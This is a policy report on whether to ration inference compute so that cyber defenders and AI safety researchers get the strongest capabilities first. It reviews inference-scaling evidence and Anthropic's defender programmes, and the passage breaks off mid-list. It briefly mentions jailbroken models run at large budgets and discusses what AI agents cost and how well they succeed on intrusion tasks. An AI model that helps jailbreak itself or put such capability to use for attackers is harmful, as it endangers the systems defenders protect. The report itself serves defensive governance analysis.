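# Rationing inference-time compute to give defenders and safety researchers the strongest AI capabilities first

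## What is inference-time compute, and what would it mean to ration it?

Inference-time compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while working on a task. With more of it, the same model can often do more, because it can reason for longer, attempt a problem several times, or run longer as an agent that operates software tools. AI companies sell this computation, and how much customers get depends mostly on how much they pay. Rationing means deciding who may use large amounts of it by some rule other than willingness to pay. For example, a developer or a government might give the largest amounts first to people who defend computer systems against intruders and to researchers who study how to make AI safe, and make them available to everyone else later.

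### Training, inference and tokens

Developers build a model in two stages and then run it many times. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word slightly more likely. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, refuse some harmful requests and, in recent models, reason at length. Running the finished model is called inference.

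In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time that employee then spends on the job. An employee who has to dictate a client's report in 10 minutes, with no second draft, will do worse than one who has 100 or 1,000 minutes to draft, criticise and rewrite. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model runs.

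Providers usually count inference in tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. An inference budget is the most tokens, money or time a model may use on one task. Reasoning modes use extra tokens because the model writes out its working before the answer, often where the user can't see it. Long-running agents use far more because software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that executes code, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the process, sometimes for hours.

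Extra compute can go into one long attempt (serial scaling) or several separate attempts (parallel scaling). Suppose a program of 200 files contains one security flaw, and a model gets 20,000 tokens to find it. That is enough to read a few files and pick out one suspicious piece of code. With 6 million tokens, a single run can read the whole program, list the suspicious places, write a test for each and follow up on the tests that fail. The same tokens could instead be divided among 300 short runs that start from different files. If each short run has a probability *p* of finding the flaw, and the runs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and *k* at 300, that chance is about 95%.

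The numbers are invented, and the formula overstates the benefit of parallel scaling in two ways. Runs of the same model are not independent, because they tend to miss the same flaws. And 300 runs may return 300 suspected flaws, which helps only if something can separate the real one from the false alarms. In software, a test that crashes the program is enough to confirm a flaw. There is no check that easy for a policy memo, which is largely why Ord expects extra inference to help most with tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time.

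Extra compute is also only one way to improve a model after training. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) distinguish "inference gain", which comes from extra compute, from "systems gain", which comes from better tools and surrounding software, and "asset gain", which comes from restricted resources such as classified data. A limit on tokens directly restricts only inference gain, but it also restricts systems gain indirectly, because elaborate agent software needs many tokens to run.

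### Who gets the extra compute when nobody rations it

Ord distinguishes two uses of large inference budgets. Inference-at-deployment is extra compute used to serve a user's request. Inference-during-training is extra compute a developer uses internally to make a model do a task better than it normally would, so that the results can serve as training data for the next model.

His example of the second is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. A neural network proposes moves, and a search procedure calls that network thousands of times per move to look ahead, which makes the combined system far stronger than the network alone. The system plays 25,000 games against itself, then the developers train the network to imitate the system's choices and repeat the process with the improved network. At the end of training, the system had an estimated playing strength of 5,185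 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Search still made the system much stronger, but the network had learned enough from it to play at a professional level without it. This training step is called distillation, which means training a model that needs less compute on the outputs of a stronger or longer-running one. It is an open question whether repeated rounds of distillation would improve language models as much, and Ord noted in 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made it work.

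Rationing customers' compute restricts only inference-at-deployment. The developer can still use as much compute as it likes internally, and can later distil a compute-intensive capability into a product that needs much less.

Ord first made this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). He claimed that inference scaling ends a period in which nearly everyone used much the same AI. Anyone could have the best assistant on the market for about a dollar a day, which he compared to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola. Then OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute.

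Ord (2025) revised the argument somewhat that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He dropped the Coca-Cola comparison but kept the claim about unequal access. He also softened several other conclusions, writing, for example, that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of keeping a model's weights secure. In a new warning relevant to rationing, he noted that someone who wants high performance on just a few dangerous tasks can concentrate compute on them, so more models can reach the necessary level.

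Both versions assume a scenario in which pre-training has nearly stopped delivering gains, which Ord acknowledged in the interview is disputed. The claim about unequal access requires only that extra inference improves results and costs money. Ord is less worried about rich customers than that a company, or the government of the country where it is based, might spend a million times the usual inference on its own important work, outside any market and unseen by the public. If nobody intervenes, these companies and governments get the largest inference budgets first, and a rationing scheme has to improve on that.

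### Allocating compute, and favouring defenders

The idea of steering compute towards good uses is older than reasoning models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls it "allocation", which means changing how compute is divided among people and projects to speed up preferred uses of AI and slow down others. Compute suits this better than data or algorithms do. Large installations are hard to hide, owners can deny people access to chips, the quantity of compute can be measured, and a few firms control the supply. Two users also cannot occupy the same chip at once, while an algorithm can be copied freely.

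Sastry and colleagues also suggest subsidising inference capacity for defensive uses of AI, for reasons close to the case for rationing. The cost of any given capability falls over time, so hardware too small or too common to regulate will eventually reach capabilities that today need a large data centre. Society might therefore use large data centres, which can be governed, to build defences before that happens. But they also call allocation "a blunt tool", because whoever allocates the compute must know beforehand which users will do good and which will do harm, and most users do some of both. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed a conditional version, in which policy would encourage companies to move compute and staff from risky work to new applications of AI, or to safety and societal resilience, if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold.

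Existing law provides little basis for rationing inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and in a now revoked US executive order count only training compute. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does require developers to account for inference compute. That requirement concerns assessing a model's risk at a large inference budget, not deciding who may have that budget.

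A second line of thought starts from the defenders. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines differential access as shaping access to advanced AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches, which shade into one another as the capabilities become more dangerous:

- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the system widely and helps defenders adopt it, with early access, discounts or technical support.
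- Manage access, for medium-risk capabilities. The developer sorts users into tiers by who they are and how well they can secure what they receive, and trusted defenders get more than the public.
- Deny by default, for the highest-risk capabilities, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state's hackers. Only a few carefully checked defenders get in.

Even the strictest approach is meant to leave some defenders better off. The framework covers only cybersecurity. Applying it to AI safety researchers is a loose analogy, since safety research has no attacker in quite the same sense.

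Limiting inference compute is one of many controls in the framework. The report groups it with rate limits and limits on how much text a model can take in at once. It warns that these general controls are cruder than ones aimed at cyber capabilities. It also advises developers to reserve computing resources and higher rate limits for the defenders they have chosen.

### The instruments

A provider or a government has six main ways to influence who gets large inference budgets.

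- Price is the default. It becomes an instrument of rationing only when the provider charges groups differently for the same tokens, say by giving a discount to vetted users, people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.
- Budget caps set a ceiling on tokens, spending, running time or the number of agents working at once, and the provider's software stops the work at the ceiling. A cap on each task alone leaves parallel scaling open, because a user can simply start more tasks. A cap on the whole account closes that route.
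- Account tiers attach different caps to different classes of user. A user moves up by passing the provider's checks.
- Credits are free or prepaid usage. They raise the budgets of chosen groups and leave everyone else's alone. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* gives the usage grants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for defenders as examples.
- Priority matters when requests exceed the available chips. The provider serves vetted users first, and the others wait or get shorter runs. With chips to spare, it changes nothing.
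- Government allocation takes several forms. A state can assign time on public supercomputers, or use a law such as the US Defense Production Act to put its own orders first in line. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a "compute reserve" that would buy up most leading chips and release them gradually, and they warn that it would raise prices and give its operators a great deal of power.

Credits and discounts help defenders get more compute, which may be worth doing for its own sake, but unlike the other methods of rationing, they don't limit anyone else. An attacker with money can still buy the same amount at list price. To give defenders a head start, a provider has to hold others back with a cap, a lower tier or a place further down the queue.

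### Rationing, withholding and refusal

Developers have two other ways to keep a dangerous capability from the wrong people, and public discussion tends to conflate all three. They can withhold the model from everyone outside a chosen group. Or they can train the model to refuse certain requests, such as writing a working attack on a named piece of software, and add filters to catch what the training misses. Under rationing, everyone uses the same model and may ask it the same things, but only some users may let it work for a long time.

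Rationing therefore applies regardless of subject matter. A cap that stops an intruder from searching a bank's code for a week also stops a biologist from running a week-long analysis of proteins. Nor can a cap prevent harmful advice that fits in 500 tokens, because any usable budget allows that many. However, a cap does not depend on recognising bad intent. Users who jailbreak a model, or talk it out of its refusals, still reach the token limit. Goemans and colleagues worry about a jailbroken model being run with a lot of inference compute, and a cap would limit that compute.

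The difference affects how to read the evidence. So far, developers have mostly helped defenders by giving them early access to a withheld model or relaxing refusals, sometimes with credits on top. If such a programme finds and fixes many flaws, that is evidence for giving defenders a better model, but usually nobody has measured how much of the benefit came from the size of their compute budgets.

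### The case for rationing

Hardly anyone has argued for this exact proposal, so we have to build the case from work done for other purposes. Sastry and colleagues give the reason to equip defenders before a capability becomes cheap. Ord gives a reason to think there may be time to do so. If capability comes from inference, the first systems at any new level will be expensive to run, and safety researchers could study them before they have much effect on the world. The proposal rests on four premises, which we test in the following sections.

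1. Large inference budgets unlock capability. There must be important tasks at which a model fails on an ordinary budget and succeeds on a large one. Ord reports that current techniques often reach a plateau beyond which more compute adds nothing, and where the plateau lies low there is little to ration.

2. Someone can limit access to those budgets. A provider controls its own servers. It has no control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run on their own hardware, and extra compute can narrow the gap between such a model and the leaders. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

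3. The advantage lasts long enough to use. In the 80,000 Hours interview the host, Rob Wiblin, supposed that costs fall by something under a factor of ten each year. At a full factor of ten, work that costs $10,000 an hour today would cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord replied that the reductions will hit a floor at some point, and nobody knows where.

4. The favoured groups turn the advantage into protection. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and a safety result has to reach the people who build the models. In an article for Lawfare, the IAPS authors complain that neither Anthropic's small circle of partners nor OpenAI's broader tiers come with a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity at the organisations that need it most.

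## How much more can a model do with a larger inference budget?

The case for rationing starts from the premise that large inference budgets let models do things they otherwise couldn't, which is true for some kinds of work. Testers have found tasks in computer intrusion, software engineering and mathematics that models complete only with a large budget. For other work, such as answering medical questions, they found that a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. None of these testers studied rationing, so any conclusion about it is an inference from their results.

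### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's success rate on a set of tasks against its inference budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues in *More compute, more capability* that a single test score is only one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising at the test's budget limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

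On many hard tasks, the success rate grows roughly logarithmically with the inference budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If *g* is the gain per doubling, the success rate at budget *B* is the rate at a starting budget *B*₀ plus *g* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points.

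| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 39 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 76 million |
| 32 million | 27% | 121 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

The last column assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget. Raising the budget from 2 to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, and raising it from 16 to 32 million adds the same amount but uses eight times as many extra tokens. A cap of 8 million tokens would give this model about half the success rate it has at 50 million, with less than a sixth of the tokens.

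Earlier reasoning models improved at a similar rate. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord looked at Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Letting it reason for up to 30 times as long raised its score on a set of hard mathematics problems by 28 percentage points, or between five and six points per doubling. He noted that the gains per doubling must eventually shrink, because no success rate can pass 100%.

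The smooth curve is an average over many tasks, and on a single kind of task the change can be abrupt. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it usually ran out of tokens before it had written anything. With 230,000 tokens it passed 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight. The agent also passed all four runs in which the instructions still gave the lower limit but the software allowed the higher one, so the limit that mattered was the one the software enforced. AISI's explanation for the smooth averages is that tasks have different minimum budgets, so each increase lets models solve more of them.

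### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, letting an agent run for longer mostly added cost, because agents lost track of what they had done, planned badly and failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published evidence that this had changed for cyber tasks. Each tested leading models from before and during November 2025 on part of its private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds of the agent's loop). Both used software that condenses the earlier part of a run so that the model can continue after its context window fills up.

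The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the newer models gained more than the older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

These runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular paid under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most of the harder ones and nearly $100 for a few. Runs with such large token totals cost less than one might expect because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, and the total counts that history each time. In one successful run from the power-electronics study, the history grew to 164,000 tokens over 153 requests, but the median request added only 2,900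 new tokens. A provider that sets a token cap therefore has to specify whether the cap counts repeated text.

The low prices do little to ration inference compute, because almost anyone can afford them. An intruder with $60 could have bought the largest budget in AISI's study.

Irregular suggests judging whether an attack is affordable by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at tiny budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes to runs that have already made a fatal error or met a problem the model cannot solve. Both organisations found this dip on difficult tasks, and the invented curve in the table has one at about 4 million tokens. An attacker who will accept any weak target can stop near the dip, but an attacker who must break into a particular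 system, or a defender who wants to find the last flaw in a particular program, may have to spend well beyond it.

The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the models rather than the software around them. It warned that the pattern might not hold elsewhere, because results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, suggested smaller gains on some software work.

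### The same test in other fields

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with release dates from May 2025 to March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software
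- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields
- the hard part of HealthBench, in which a grading model scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors

They added earlier AISI data from ten models on two cyber benchmarks. One is a set of 71 separate hacking challenges. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

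Each model made five attempts at each task, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the cyber benchmarks. Within an attempt, it could revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. Depending on the condition, it received only confirmation that each answer had been saved, or feedback on whether the answer was right (for HealthBench, how many points it had earned). An attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct. This makes the results without feedback look better than they would be in practice, because a real user would have to know which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

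Each published gain measures the improvement from the token budget that other testers typically use to the new limit. Where testers' budgets vary, the starting point is the top of their range. Because the distance from starting point to limit differs so much between gains, the last column of the table gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Budget range (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
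|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. FrontierMath is a weak basis for any precise claim because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 12 percentage points is about one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of those problems in training.

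The results on the two software benchmarks seem to conflict with AISI's later post, which reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same pair by about 25%. This is mostly because the comparisons start from different budgets. Typical budgets for TerminalBench run from about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of that range, after most of the gain had occurred. Scores were also still rising for all six models, but the range from 7.3 to 10 million is too short to show much of the increase. SWE-Bench Pro scores had flattened by 16 million. On this evidence, a cap of 1 million tokens would considerably limit what software engineers could do with a model, while a cap of 16 million would have very little effect.

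Every model's scores on HealthBench levelled off within the benchmark's usual budget of 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the grading, the agent software, or a lack of medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply. At the other extreme, all ten models were still improving on the hacking challenges at 50 million tokens.

In much of the study, the models stopped making progress before they ran out of tokens. The researchers ended an attempt when a model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful attempts ended this way, so a token limit would have made no difference to them. On TerminalBench, where agents had more to try, over a third of unsuccessful attempts used the whole token budget.

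### Longer tasks need larger budgets

A larger budget also lets a model complete longer tasks. AISI measures this with the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. On narrow cyber tasks, the horizon of the best current models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

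Newer models gain more from the extra tokens. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the improvement between generations came from newer models solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently on tasks that were already possible. If both trends continue, the gap between people with small budgets and people with large ones will grow with each generation.

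AISI links these results to how long the tasks take people. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose with time roughly as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that relationship holds, a task that takes twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rough illustrations, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, rise much faster than that, so they are a poor guide to how many tokens longer tasks need. The Last Ones is a firmer example. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

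Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects that such figures combine. A bigger job takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more paid hours, and the cost relative to human labour can stay the same. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, would reserve the term inference scaling for paying more per unit of work. AISI's horizons seem to involve both effects. The budget rises from 2.5 million tokens for a 2-hour horizon to 50 million for a 14-hour one, which is an increase from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens per hour. So a token cap limits both the compute a model can use per unit of work and the size of the job a user can hand over in one piece. A skilled user can sometimes get round the second limit by dividing the job and carrying the results from one run to the next.

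The benefit of a larger budget is less clear for ordinary software repairs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 such tasks. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Experts' ratings of how long a task would take a developer correlated only weakly with the tokens used (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

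These results are compatible with AISI's. Runs are often long because the agent is struggling, so comparing long runs with short ones does not show how a cap would have affected either. Bai and colleagues also counted all the tokens the agents used, including wasted ones, while AISI counted the fewest tokens that any successful run needed. But the findings from Bai and colleagues do mean that high token use is not a sign of a capable or dangerous run.

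### One long run or several short ones

A cap on each run still allows many runs in parallel, so its effect depends partly on whether many short runs work as well as one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting the ten as a success if at least one was right. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs did better on average on all five main benchmarks. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, by 6 points on TerminalBench, and by about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. To use this method in practice, a person or an automated check would still have to identify which run was right.

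Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only if each run is long enough to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also gain less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did slightly worse with ten runs than with one.

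If a provider limited each TerminalBench run to 1 million tokens but allowed unlimited runs, users who could check the results would lose little, because ten such runs do better than a single run of 10 million tokens. A limit of 100,000 tokens would hurt them much more. Short, separate runs cannot complete a network intrusion in which each step builds on the last, however many runs there are, unless the user saves the progress from each run and passes it to the next.

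In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) followed agents much further, to 100 million tokens per session. They gave four coding agents 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where every attempt gets a score and the score can always be improved. They compared an agent's best result at one budget with its best at another and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players.

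Extra independent attempts have an exact value on the Elo scale. Suppose two sides use the same model, one making *n* independent attempts and the other *m*, and the side with the best attempt wins. Each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Those are odds of *n* to *m*, or a difference of 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*) Elo points. Making ten times as many attempts is therefore worth 400 points on any task of this kind.

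At small budgets, several agents gained faster than the yardstick because they built on what they had already learned in the session. At the largest budgets, all four were still improving, but in the combined results they gained more slowly than the yardstick, so a fresh start would have used the tokens better. On a packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. The strongest human contestants on a similar kind of task kept improving for days and overtook the agents. METR (2026) also expects agents' curves to flatten sooner than people's on most tasks today, but says this could change.

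At tens of millions of tokens, the total a user can use across all runs matters more than the length of any one run.

### Where extra compute stops helping

The most sceptical analysis is Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). He wanted to know whether developers could get round a limit on training compute by using more inference. He wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international limit of this kind. He grouped models by the number of tokens they had used and averaged the ten best published scores in each group. In every period he examined, the averages levelled off past some number of tokens, although that number generally grew over time.

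Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. In his example, models trained with around 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while models trained with around 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a smaller factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that he cites from Villalobos and Atkinson.

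The plateaus he found do not contradict AISI's rising curves, because the tasks were different. His data come mostly from question-and-answer tests and leave out repeated attempts. They also compare different models at different budgets, whereas AISI tested each model across a range of budgets. Many of his training figures are estimates. For rationing, the exchange rate between training and tokens matters more than the plateau. It suggests that someone shut out of the best model could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in training by using 14 to 25 times the tokens, on tasks where the weaker model has not yet plateaued.

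Performance also plateaus in some long agent runs. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models through further training. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token budget. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, but the task required a different one.

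### Buying proofs of open problems

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of what more spending on inference can achieve, because a computer can check a proof completely. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify.

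Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

A pricing error nearly doubled Astra's spending limit in one run, which raised the number of solutions from two to three. The software charged Astra's tokens at about half their real price, so its failed attempts actually used $545 to $572 each. In the third solution, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. The disproof cost $405, which was over the intended limit, so Epoch left it out of the official score.

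Epoch then made more attempts with larger budgets and different agent software. The number of solved conjectures rose to five, and total spending passed $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Two of the five were solved in only one of three attempts each, at costs of $363 and $617. Epoch attempted 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", but stress that the extra attempts were unsystematic. Some of the money was spent solving the same conjectures again, so the figures do not give a reliable cost per additional solution.

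Even so, spending eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many solutions, and in the official run the choice of model mattered at least as much as the budget. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by someone by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs from OpenAI. Epoch's list does not record what those proofs cost, so it can't be used to separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget.

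### What a compute limit would restrict

These results largely support Ord's expectation that extra compute helps most with work that can be checked. AISI likewise expects weaker gains where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, telling models whether their answers were right nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. But scores on SWE-Bench Pro flattened even though it comes with automatic tests, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved somewhat even without feedback.

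A limit on inference compute would therefore mainly affect long jobs with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a network, searching a large program for a rare flaw, making code faster or proving a theorem. Defenders, attackers and some safety researchers all do this kind of work. The limit would have little effect on answers to medical questions or short software repairs.

The effect of a cap depends as much on its level as on the kind of work. A cap of 1 million tokens would hinder ordinary programming. A cap of 10 million would allow most ordinary programming, but the model could no longer complete AISI's simulated network attack in one run, or the 8% of AISI's cyber tasks that needed more than that. A cap of 50 million would restrict little that these studies measured. However, AISI reports that the latest models did even better with more than 100 million tokens, and that one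 used up to a billion to rebuild existing software from scratch.

A cap would also become less effective as models improve. On AISI's hacking challenges, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so a cap that blocks a given attack this year may allow it next year, even if the price of a token stays the same. Lowering the cap to compensate would take more away from everyone else, because newer models also gain the most from a large budget. Before setting a cap for each new model, a provider would have to measure again how performance changes with budget.

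## Who receives large inference budgets today?

AI companies give large inference budgets mainly to customers who pay for them. Anthropic and OpenAI also run programmes for defenders. Some of these include a lot of free compute, but they mainly give members access to a model that the public can't use, or fewer refusals from a publicly available one.

### Paying by the token or by the month

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model for technical work, on 9 November 2026. The model costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output, 20% less than the previous version, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic caches text that the model has already read in a run and charges $0.20 per million tokens to read it again, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

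Most tokens in a long run are repeated history, so they are billed at the cache price. Suppose a run uses 50 million tokens, AISI's limit in its March study, of which 48 million are cached, 1.5 million are new input and 500,000 are output. The run would cost about $42, excluding the charge for writing text to the cache, compared with about $416 without a cache. The token mix is invented, but the result is in line with what AISI paid. A thousand such runs would cost about $42,000, which a large company or a well-funded criminal group could afford but most individuals could not.

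Customers can also pay for speed. Fable's fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price per token, so an agent working without a break can cost up to five times as much per hour. For a defender racing to fix a flaw before someone exploits it, the extra speed may be worth more than a longer run. OpenAI's Pro and Google's Deep Think modes instead use more compute on each question. Both companies have sold these modes as part of their more expensive subscriptions, and OpenAI's version prompted Ord's remark about a tenfold price.

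Anthropic's subscriptions divide users by what they pay each month. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets out the rules:

- Free users can't use Fable models.
- Users on the Pro plan, and on standard seats in business plans, pay for all their Fable use through pay-as-you-go credits.
- Users on the Max and Ultra plans, and on premium business seats, can spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable models at no extra cost.

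Anthropic's Max plan costs $100 a month. Its "priority access" gives subscribers new models and features early but doesn't promise that their requests will be processed sooner. Subscribers who reach the weekly limit can buy credits to keep using Fable, so the limit applies only to the work the subscription covers, and customers with more money can exceed it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's best-known exception to allocation by price is Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

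Glasswing provided compute as well as a model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the research preview, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If about 50 initial partners had shared all the credits equally, each would have received $2 million. At those prices, that would buy 16 billion output tokens if none of it went on input. Actual shares probably varied widely, but a partner could clearly afford many runs at the largest budgets AISI tested.

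In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, which the first group had mostly lacked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It was choosing organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do rather than by how much they could achieve with extra compute.

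Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times as large, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Neither number separates the effect of the credits from that of the stronger model.

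### Three tiers of permission

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The programme had previously given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, two model families less powerful than Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the new version has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

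- Defense Access is for investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking suspected flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as staff certifications or published research, and each can have up to 75 users.
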